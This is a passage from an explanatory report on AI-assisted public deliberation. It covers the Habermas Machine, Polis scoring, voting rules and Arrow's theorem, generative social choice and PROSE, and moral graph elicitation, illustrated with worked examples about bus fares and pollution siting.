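This is encouraging, though the measure is crude. Positions along the line correlated at only 0.64 with the positions people reported. The line also runs from yes to no, so it shows which side a statement leans towards but not whose reasons it includes. Ruth and a pensioner without a bank card would be on the same side, and a statement could give that side its full weight while including only the pensioner's reasons. An average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence.

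Positions given more weight in the text did not persuade people more often. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they had seen more statements favouring it. A shift towards the majority can be a reasonable response to good arguments, but the study did not assess the arguments' quality.

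### A representative sample

Most of the participants came from an online research platform. To test the machine on a better cross-section of the public, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies by lot. The foundation selected 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions.

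People endorsed the group statements about as strongly as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit did not change.

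If separate groups all move the same way, they may have found the better arguments, or the model may have nudged them. The researchers tested for nudging by checking whether groups moved further towards "agree" when the model's statements leaned that way. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest influence remains possible.

The assembly also left out the stages where a real citizens' assembly hears from experts and examines evidence. The machine doesn't check facts, so if participants are badly informed, its statements may be too. A regulator asking about kidney allocation or air pollution would have to supply the evidence separately, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* recommends.

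### Later and rival systems

DeepMind's team designed and ran all these experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable. Other researchers have built different systems for similar purposes.

Pol.is, which is older than the Habermas Machine, asks participants to vote on each other's short statements and uses the votes to map groups of people who think alike. It handles many participants well and does not need to produce a single text, but it makes less use of people's reasons. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any work, because they still have to read, write and come back for the next round. It proposes giving each person an AI delegate.

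Some systems involve no human participants. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes one called Self-Agreement, in which GPT-3 generates a range of opinions and evaluates them. This may be a cheap way to produce training data, but a regulator can't use it to learn what the public values.

Some evidence supports a simple basic design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a benchmark that tested elaborate protocols in which several models deliberate with each other. Simply generating several answers and choosing the best outperformed the best of these protocols by a factor of six. The Habermas Machine also generates many drafts and chooses one, although it bases the choice on predictions about real people.

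### Groups larger than five

A regulator would usually want to hear from far more than five people. Current language models can read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine would still work well with that many. Tessler and colleagues identify two main risks.

The first is that statements may become bland as groups grow. Five people can often agree on something specific, but in a larger group, someone is more likely to object to any specific claim. A system that maximises endorsement may therefore produce a short statement with little content. The panel's good ratings for informativeness don't rule this out, because they come from small groups.

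The other risk is that the model invents opinions. A member of a group of five can check the statement against the group's opinions in a couple of minutes. Checking it against a thousand opinions of average length would mean reading 65,000 words. A second model could help look for errors, but general-purpose AI judges performed poorly on DeliberationBank, which is a reason for caution.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes to avoid both problems by combining small groups in tiers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in clusters of ten, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could inspect the result at each level, and no step would involve more than ten texts.

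The tiers could also filter out objections that few people share. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 residents have Ruth's worry about cash and the organisers assign seats at random. About 43 tables would have nobody who shares it, 38 would have one person and 19 two or more. At most tables where the objection came up, only one person would be there to get it into a statement written for ten. It would then have to survive two more rounds of merging, in competition with statements from tables where nobody had raised it.

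Tiers can also distort majorities. If each level took a majority vote, a proposal could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more influence than a majority vote does, which should reduce this risk, but nobody has tested whether it does so across three levels. Tessler and colleagues also do not say who would rank the drafts at the upper levels. If the reward model did it, it would have to predict a whole table's preferences from the table's statement, although it was trained only on individuals.

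Summarising European Parliament speeches in stages reduced the effect of speaking order, but the gaps between parties and languages remained. Tiers may similarly make the process easier to check without making it fairer to every group.

### Whether agreement is the right target

Several critics accept that the machine produces popular statements but deny that this is the purpose of deliberation. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks that AI could be useful in deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce. In Zaghouani's account of the argument, Habermas saw consensus as something that proper discussion already presupposes, and did not think that organisers should steer a discussion towards it.

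Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design puts too much weight on agreement and reduces people to supplying opinions and rating texts. He also argues that the AI system set the political agenda, because a language model generated the questions for discussion. This overstates the model's role, since the researchers wrote 175 sample questions and vetted its output, but he is right that the participants had no say in the agenda. The vetting also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the system has not been tested on the hardest questions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the general hope that technology will repair democratic institutions.

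In the kidney reform, for example, almost everybody involved could have endorsed a statement that the rule should treat patients of all ages fairly and make good use of every kidney. That statement would have done well in a simulated election, but it would not have helped the committee that had to decide how many life years to give up for the sake of older patients.

The designers reply that people can find common ground without sharing an opinion. A group statement can report that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, and people may endorse it because they think it describes the disagreement fairly. A regulator that knew exactly where people disagreed, and why, would have a much better idea of which trade-offs it had to justify.

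I think the reply succeeds as a defence of AI mediators in general but is less convincing for the Habermas Machine as it stands.

The machine picks the statement it predicts people will endorse most, so it will choose one that describes their disagreement only if they seem likely to prefer that to a vaguer statement that hides it.

Zaghouani's design would make the map compulsory. Every draft would need a line naming the value conflicts that remain, and each phrase would link back to the comments behind it. To check a link, the software would remove a comment, write the draft again and see whether the phrase changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Instead of looking only at endorsement, the system would choose the draft with the highest value of

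α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main clusters of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights in advance.

Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint and has not tested it with participants. The design also relies on software to measure how similar a draft and a comment are in meaning. The software might score a phrase about "passengers who rely on cash" as a close match for Ruth's comment, and the penalty for erasing her objection would then be small. The right to challenge a clause would probably protect her better than the formula.

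### Adding friction on purpose

The Habermas Machine takes a group through three questions in about an hour, while the Digital Democracy Lab deliberately slowed people down. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lab's four workshops, held in late 2024 in Brussels, Kraków, Madrid and Dublin with about 70 people in total. Each workshop spent two and a half to five hours on a single question, how the EU could support a fair transition for workers as AI changes the labour market.

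The participants met in person and used a chatbot built on GPT-4 as an expert adviser. It drew its answers from 30 academic, policy and news sources, which participants could see and choose between. The chatbot did not draft group statements, so the workshops are an alternative to AI mediation, not a direct test of it.

The organisers built in several obstacles, which they call "meaningful frictions". The most important was that the group had to agree on a single question for a facilitator to type into the chatbot, instead of each person questioning it alone. In several sessions, this led people to discuss what they wanted to know before moving on to solutions.

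Another obstacle made the system's profiling visible. Each person took a 30-question quiz that assigned them one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and the labels influenced how the chatbot framed its answers. Many participants complained that the labels were simplistic and polarising. The chatbot also wrote in a deliberately flat, official style, which led people to look for omissions and contradictions in its answers.

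The workshops exposed differences that a single standard system might miss. Participants in Kraków distrusted government sources, while some in Madrid were uneasy about news media. Groups in both cities asked questions about local problems that the chatbot couldn't answer.

The evidence that friction helps is thin. It consists of field notes and conversations with the facilitators afterwards, with no comparison group and no measure of whether anybody's views changed. None of the groups represented the public, and everyone in the Kraków group was an economics student. Some of the friction came from software faults that merely frustrated people.

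The method also depends on skilled human facilitators, so extending it to thousands of participants is expensive. A regulator could still use parts of it. For example, a group using the Habermas Machine could agree on the question before anyone wrote an opinion, which would partly address Palomo Hernández's complaint about the agenda.

### What is lost when participants never meet

Keeping people apart prevents anyone from dominating the discussion and lets people state an unpopular view without worrying about how others will react. In surveys after the DeepMind sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they often said they had learned about other people's views.

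But they could not ask each other questions. If Tom doesn't understand why Ruth cares about cash, he has to rely on whatever part of her explanation appears in the group statement. In a conversation, he could ask her, and she might realise that she had left out the most important part. They also can't hear each other's tone of voice or see each other's facial expressions, so it is harder to tell a mild preference from a serious fear.

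Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that much of the value of deliberation lies in this kind of friction. He notes that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more, and he worries that the result is a "consensus machine". People might also question a statement less if they assume a computer is neutral.

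Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that trust and empathy may suffer, and that a policy may be harder to put into practice if the people it affects don't trust each other. How much this matters probably depends on the task. Trust may be less important when a regulator wants to know which of two drafts people prefer. It matters more when one group has to accept a loss for another's benefit, as older kidney patients would have done under some of the proposed rules. Tessler and colleagues also argue that face-to-face meetings disadvantage people who can't get a seat, because a decision usually affects far more people than a room can hold.

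Software can also bring people together to talk. Stanford's online platform for Deliberative Polls uses an automated moderator to run small video discussions. According to a 2023 study that Tessler and colleagues cite, participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators, including on whether they had learned about people very different from themselves. The platform moderates the conversation but does not write group statements. A regulator could have people talk by video first and then use the Habermas Machine to draft a statement, but the DeepMind experiments did not test that combination.

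## How different views are counted and combined

Choosing an aggregation rule, which combines people's views into one result, means choosing between values. Hofweber and colleagues give no figures for their example of a city siting polluting plants, but invented figures show how much the result depends on the rule.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a city has five neighbourhoods of equal size and three plans for its polluting plants. The table gives the harm to each neighbourhood, measured in extra hospital admissions a year.

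| Plan | Docks | Mills | Hill | Park | Lake | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Two main sites | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Evenly spread | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

If residents vote for the plan that harms their own neighbourhood least, the one-site plan beats each of the others by four neighbourhoods to one. Minimising total harm would lead to the plan that uses the two main sites, while protecting the worst-off neighbourhood would lead to the even spread, although that puts five more people in hospital than the two-site plan.

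The three rules weigh the same facts differently. Majority voting gives each neighbourhood an equal say, however much it stands to lose. Minimising total admissions treats every admission as equally bad, wherever it happens. The third rule gives priority to whoever would suffer most.

Hofweber and colleagues propose giving more say to those who would suffer most, but even this can be done in different ways. One is to weight each vote by the difference in harm between the two plans for that neighbourhood. The Docks then outvotes the other four by 14 to 9 when the choice is between one site and two. This method always gives the same answer as comparing total harm, so the plan with two main sites wins overall, and one site ties with the even spread. Another way is to weight each vote by the worst harm the neighbourhood faces under any plan, which is 20 for the Docks, 6 for the Mills and 4 for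 each of the rest. The even spread then beats both alternatives. An official who wrote "weight votes by harm" into a procedure would still have to make the most important decision, how to set the weights, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate their harm.

The neighbourhoods can't easily settle this by voting on the rule, because four of the five would vote for majority voting. It would be fairer to choose the rule before anybody knows where the plants might go.

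### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest-sounding conditions at once. The theorem covers rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a consistent collective ranking. If there are at least three options and at least two people, these conditions conflict:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
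- If everybody ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y, and not on what they think of other options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Pairwise majority voting fails the first condition. It ranks the three plant plans, but it can't rank the options in the seven-person example from the last section, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The Schulze method breaks such cycles but fails the third condition. It put A above C in that example, but if B had dropped out, C would have beaten A by 4 to 3.

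A regulator that relies on rankings therefore has to give up at least one of Arrow's four conditions. Majority voting still often produces a consistent ranking, and the theorem doesn't apply to rules that use more information than rankings contain. Minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off both satisfy all four conditions, restated for harm figures, because they compare the size of one neighbourhood's loss with another's. The theorem doesn't determine which of these two rules a regulator should use.

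Comparable figures are easier to get for hospital admissions than for values, because two people may both call fairness "very important" and mean different things by it.

### How much rankings can cost

A ranking shows that the Docks and the Lake disagree, but not that the Docks has far more to lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a rule can lose because rankings leave out this information. They represent how much each person would benefit from each option as a utility between 0 and 1. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the rule chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

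In the model, people compare two options at a time and answer with some randomness. Their chance of choosing each option follows the same curve as in the Habermas Machine's reward model, except that a number, β, multiplies the difference in utility. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the option that is better for them. Because of the randomness, the pooled answers contain some information about how strongly people feel, since people who are nearly indifferent answer almost at random and those with a lot at stake answer consistently.

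It isn't enough information, though. When each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If β is 5, a person who gains everything from one option and nothing from the other chooses correctly more than 99% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, which means that even the best rule could deliver only about 40% of the possible benefit, however many people are asked.

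A method called maximal lotteries essentially reaches this limit. It chooses between options at random, with the odds set so that no rival would be expected to win a majority against the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, does worse. It fits a single set of scores to everybody's answers, as if one user had given them all. Its distortion can be about twice the limit when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, as it normally does.

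These are worst cases, and the results don't show how common bad cases are. They still give a regulator good reason to ask people how much they have at stake as well as which option they prefer. The Habermas Machine avoids the imaginary user by predicting each participant's scores separately, but it then reduces the scores to rankings before counting them.

### How Polis looks for common ground

Polis (spelled "Pol.is" in the last section) uses simple votes on many short statements instead of rankings. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes its method and credits Polis with informing Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing.

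The votes go into a table, or matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An entry is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. Most entries are blank because participants vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which participants differ most, and plots each person as a point on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together. A method called k-means divides the points into clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and moving the centres until they stop changing.

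These clusters are what The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* calls subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of every group that agrees and multiplies the shares together:

score = product over all groups g of (agreements in g + 1) / (votes in g + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. With no votes, the estimate is one half.

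Suppose 100 people discuss cash on buses and fall into groups of 80 and 20. Ending cash payments has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or 74 people in total. Selling prepaid travel cards for cash in local shops has the support of 65% of each group, or 65 people. A simple count ranks the first statement higher. Polis multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, so the first statement scores about 0.09 and the second about 0.42, ignoring small corrections. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the formula is meant to let even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly.

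Multiplying the groups' approval rates is another value choice. Blair and colleagues give the example of a statement supported by 60 people across a group of 70 and a group of 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large group support it, the score rises to 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval in any group, so the even 60% scores higher. The difference may not matter much in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two scores are closely correlated on Polis data. It also suggests that statements bridge groups less by being vague than by proposing something concrete that both sides can accept.

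### What Polis can miss

The formula can reward agreement only across the groups the software has found. If people divide one way over cost and another way over safety, a single map may hide one of the divisions.

Blair and colleagues tested this on approval votes by 2,836 people for the 12 candidates in France's 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval and drew supporters from across the political spectrum, but Polis's formula ranked him 11th. It ranked the far-left Arlette Laguiller first because of where the clusters happened to fall, even though her support was more concentrated.

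Missing votes are a bigger problem. The researchers hid some of the French votes and checked whether each method still produced the ranking it gave with complete data. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes remained. When they simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, the ranking at low voting rates tended to reverse the original order. In the public Polis datasets they examined, participants had cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes.

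The tests used the researchers' own version of the Polis method, which sorted people into clusters once at the end, whereas Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive. The researchers did check their scores against official ones. The tests also used presidential candidates rather than policy statements, so the result is more a warning about the method than a measure of how often real consultations go wrong.

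Their alternative replaces fixed groups with a separate division for each statement y, between people who approve of it and people who don't. A statement x scores well on a division if it has support on both sides, and its final score is the average over every y. In one version, this amounts to adding up how often each pair of x's supporters disagree about other statements. The rankings stayed much more stable when votes were missing. But the method assumes that the statements fairly represent what divides people, and a batch of off-topic statements would create divisions that don't matter.

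In a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, different formulas applied to the same votes from 339 people produced different top statements. The Polis formula chose a concern that customers would face higher prices and spend less. One of the alternatives chose a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, and another chose one calling the policy a good but imperfect start on inequality. An official who saw only the top statement would therefore get a different impression of the discussion depending on the formula.

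### Generative social choice

Polis also can't find common ground that nobody has written down, so if no participant thinks of the prepaid card, it can't win. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements. It produces a slate, a small set of statements that together represent the population, instead of one statement for everybody. The statements in a slate may contradict each other.

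The method needs answers to two kinds of query. A discriminative query returns person i's utility for statement α, written u_i(α), which is how highly that person would rate it. A generative query takes a group of people S and a number r, and returns the statement that makes the r-th highest rating in the group as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, the statement is chosen to please the least satisfied member as much as possible. If r is 1, it needs to please only one member.

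With n people and room for k statements, each statement should represent about n/k people. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits it. It first looks for the statement that n/k people would rate most highly, going by the lowest rating among them. It adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the n/k people who like it most, and removes them from later rounds. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate is full.

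Fish and colleagues prove that if every answer is correct, the slate satisfies a fairness condition called balanced justified representation. Write ω(i) for the statement assigned to person i. The condition requires a way of sharing the statements out equally (up to rounding) for which no group S, possible statement α and rating θ satisfy all of these:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

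If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and there is a statement that all its members would rate at θ or higher, then at least one member must be assigned a statement they rate at θ or higher. This applies to every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has proposed. The group's other members may still be assigned statements they rate below θ.

The requirement to share statements out equally among participants keeps the slate in proportion to their views. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each side would include everyone's view, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided.

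### Six residents and two statements

Suppose six residents each rate three possible statements about buses from 0 (captures my view very poorly) to 6 (captures it exceptionally well). There is room for two statements, so each should represent three people.

| Statement | Nadia | Tom | Leila | Grace | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: End cash, with free cards for pensioners | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
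| B: Keep cash on every route | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C: Paying should be easy for everybody | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, the algorithm compares the third-highest rating for each statement, which is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. It chooses A and assigns it to Nadia, Tom and Leila. Among the three people left, the lowest rating is 4 for B and 3 for C, so the algorithm chooses B. The slate contains both real positions and leaves out C, the bland one. No three people could all do better with another statement, so the slate meets the condition.

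Now suppose the language model makes the same kind of mistake about Ruth as before. It predicts that she would give B a 2, and its other 17 predictions are correct. The first round still selects A. In the second, the lowest predicted rating among the three remaining residents is 2 for B and 3 for C, so the algorithm chooses C. Grace, Owen and Ruth get a statement they rate at 3, although they would all have given B at least 4. This breaks the fairness condition, because they make up half the residents and deserve half the slate.

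The software would not detect this because, according to its own predictions, Ruth isn't in the group that wants to keep cash and the slate is perfectly fair.

### The first test with people

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024, for a later version of their paper. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views at length and rate five example statements. The algorithm, with GPT-4o answering its queries, then produced five new statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

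A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average on the 0–6 scale, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one rated it below the midpoint.

Most of the credit for these impressive results may belong to the language model. The researchers also gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and simply asked it for five representative statements. That slate received an average rating of 5.15, and 78 people put their statement in the top two categories. The algorithm did better in a check for neglected groups, which looked for people who would all have preferred the same statement from the other slate, as the fairness condition defines preference. The largest such group had five members for the algorithm's slate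 and nine for the simpler method's slate. A violation required 20, so neither slate failed, though the check could only use the ten statements that people had rated.

The algorithm requires the model to consider everyone at once, which becomes impractical with thousands of people. If people's opinions follow some reasonably simple structure, the proof still holds when the model is given only random samples. These samples don't have to grow with the population, but they do grow with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate. For five statements, that factor is 625, and the proof multiplies it by a measure of how complex opinions are, so the guarantee could require a sample of thousands of people.

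### Word limits and imperfect answers

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) made the method more practical in two ways. The first was to replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. If 80 people share 160 words, each person is entitled to two words, so a group of 20 is entitled to a 40-word statement. Larger groups can have longer, more detailed statements, while a small group can still have a sentence. Nobody has to decide in advance how many positions there are.

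The second change was to allow for mistakes. Their analysis uses four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is how far the generated statement may fall short of the rating requested.
- γ is the share of the available supporters that the generated statement attracts.
- μ allows for the model writing less than the word limit permits.

With perfect answers, β and δ are 0, and γ and μ are 1. Otherwise, the algorithm protects a group only if the group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and every member's statement is more than 2β + δ rating levels worse than the one they could have had. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using such queries can improve on the 2β + δ margin.

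The prediction for Ruth is wrong by two levels, so β is 2 and the guarantee allows a shortfall of four levels. Grace, Owen and Ruth could have had a statement only one to three levels better, so the guarantee does not protect them.

The algorithm did better in simulations than its theoretical worst case. With perfect answers, its strongest version produced a fair slate in all 100 simulated populations. With small errors of every kind, including predicted ratings wrong by up to one point on a scale up to 20 points wide, 45 of the 100 slates broke the exact fairness condition. When the rating errors were doubled and the other errors were made worse, all 100 slates broke it, although usually by much less than the theory permits.

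### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, which also runs on GPT-4o. Fish and colleagues' version needed a detailed survey, but PROSE needs only some text from each person and a word limit. This makes it better suited to the comments regulators already receive.

The tests used three sets of 80 patient reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, and suggestions from 41 people on Polis for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, and it beat all four alternative methods on every dataset. The researchers also checked 100 other possible statements for each dataset to see whether a group with a fair claim to one had lost out. They found such a group for 5% to 19% of the statements under PROSE, compared with 13% to 68% under the alternatives. The exact condition allows none, so PROSE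 came closer to a fair slate than the alternatives did but still fell short of the condition.

GPT-4o rated these slates, using a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used. No people rated them, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a substitute for asking users. The obesity results are also less convincing than the overall figures suggest. One of the rival slates, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews, scored 3.15 against PROSE's 3.39, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

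PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes on each of these small datasets and processed up to 25 million input tokens (pieces of words). *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also notes that answering generative queries takes many calls to a language model. This much processing is manageable for one consultation but awkward for a system that has to respond immediately.

### How accurate the predictions are

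All these guarantees concern people's real ratings, but the software only has predicted ones. Fish and colleagues measured the gap by hiding one of the five ratings each participant had given to example statements and asking GPT-4o to predict it. The average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, and most of its mistakes involved ratings only one point apart.

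An average error of 0.93 is good enough for many purposes, but it can't be used as β in the formula. β must be the largest error for any person and any statement, and individual errors can be much larger than the average. If a single prediction could be wrong by three points, 2β would be 6, the full width of the scale, and the guarantee would rule out nothing.

The conditions were also favourable, because participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and the model saw their ratings of the other four statements, with explanations. A model would have much less information about someone who sends a regulator two angry sentences.

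Random mistakes matter less in larger groups than they did for the six residents, because a group well above the size needed for a statement will still get one if the model misplaces a few members. Mistakes that fall mostly on one group, such as people who write in non-standard English, are more serious. The model may scatter that group's members across other groups, so that a position with plenty of support appears to have little.

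*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) found signs of this problem in simulations. It counted against a statement if a group could point to enough alternatives that all its members would prefer, and larger groups needed fewer alternatives. Statements written by a language model did well when the model was properly tuned to the population, and significantly worse when it wasn't. Choosing from a limited set of statements by the Schulze method or by counting first choices could also give poor results. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the study shows that these failures are possible but not how common they would be with real people.

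Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify" when the stakes are high. Participants would rate the finished slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group. If Grace had written "Keep cash on every route", she, Owen and Ruth would all rate it above the bland statement on the slate, which would reveal the mistake. The check uses real ratings, so it works regardless of why the model mispredicted Ruth's. However, it can find only objections that somebody has put into words, and participants still have to do some of the rating that the predictions were supposed to spare them.

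## Value stewardship in practice

Value stewardship means helping people or a community state, keep and revise their values without replacing those values. The methods in the last section count how people rate statements, while value stewardship aims to preserve their reasons as well.

### What rankings and free text leave out

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two usual ways of recording what people want, rankings and free text, both fail to preserve what people care about.

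A ranking reflects everything that influenced a choice, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships gives the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Because rankings leave out reasons, they also make a dispute over free speech and content moderation look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.

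Economists have tried to repair rankings by correcting for biases or leaving out choices driven by addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone then has to decide which influences to leave out, and the rankings can't settle that. The point is fair, but their own approach also needs someone to decide what counts as a value.

People can give reasons in free text, but nothing requires them to. "Family values" might sum up a detailed view of child welfare, or it might only show which party the writer supports. Short principles can also be too vague to apply. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't determine whether the system should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

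Edelman and colleagues argue mainly from examples like this one. Their complaint is convincing for slogans and one-line principles, but less convincing for the long comments regulators often receive. Ruth's comment states her reason plainly, and a good language model would probably understand it.

### Four ways to structure a value

The proposed alternative is a thick model of value, a structured record of what people care about and why. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can build a sentence but not what they can say. They describe four kinds of structure, and a system can use several.

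A system can restrict the topic or format of the values it accepts. For example, it might accept only things that people consider part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" for someone who wants money only as a means to something else.

Another possible requirement is that a rule counts as a community's norm only if the members accept it or follow it in practice. The promise to give living kidney donors priority would probably qualify, because the allocation rules had put it into effect.

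Another possibility is to test whether a value is fit for its purpose. Honesty passes because it is useful to many different people in many situations. A norm might pass if people could justify it to each other.

Finally, a system can record improvements in values. To count as an improvement, a new value would have to correct an omission in an old one or reconcile two that conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the listener, which helps explain when each should come first.

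Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### How to build a moral graph

*Full-Stack Alignment* develops the example of moral graph elicitation furthest. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this method on 500 Americans. All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, so its praise for the method isn't independent. They designed the method to guide chatbot training, but a regulator could ask the same kind of question about its own decisions.

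The process starts with a contested case. In one of the three cases used, a Christian girl tells ChatGPT that she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Participants say what ChatGPT should consider when it replies, rather than answering her themselves.

GPT-4 then interviews each participant. Most people begin with a goal, a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It might ask about a time the participant made a similar choice, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to.

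The software uses the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. The list should include only things that matter to the person for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second check reflects what she values in friendship.

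This format can distinguish values that share a name. Two people might both value honesty, for example, but one might mean matching every claim to the strength of the evidence and the other noticing how a listener could misunderstand. The participant can ask for changes until the card seems right. If the software classifies the value as one that somebody else has already expressed, it shows the participant the existing card instead of a new one.

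Participants then compare the cards. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Value A counts as wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it against other concerns.

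If most of the participants who judge a story agree, the software draws a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. These links form a moral graph, a map of values in which each link applies to a particular situation, such as advising someone in distress.

The last step is to find the wisest values for each situation. The researchers used PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. It treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from values that score highly themselves. In the standard version,

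score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of score(u)/links(u) over every value u that links to v

Here N is the number of values, links(u) is the number of links leading out of u, and d is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing links shares its score equally among all the values.

### A small graph

Suppose a regulator interviews residents about whether buses should stop taking cash, and the interviews produce four cards:

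- Short waits: how long people stand at the stop.
- Familiar habits: whether people can go on paying in the way they know.
- Nobody stranded: who would be unable to travel at all.
- Safe access: whether everybody can still make the trip, and make it without putting themselves in danger.

Residents judge "nobody stranded" to be a wiser value than "short waits" or "familiar habits". They judge "safe access" to be wiser than "nobody stranded", because a woman hiding from a violent husband may be able to pay by card, but not safely.

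| Value | Links received | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe access | 1 | 0.41 |
| Nobody stranded | 2 | 0.34 |
| Short waits | 0 | 0.13 |
| Familiar habits | 0 | 0.13 |

Counting links would put "nobody stranded" first. PageRank puts "safe access" first because its one incoming link comes from a value that two others link to. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

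This could help with rare objections. Ruth might be the only person to think of "safe access", but it can still win if others recognise it as an improvement. In a summary of comments, her point would have to compete with others on how many people raised it.

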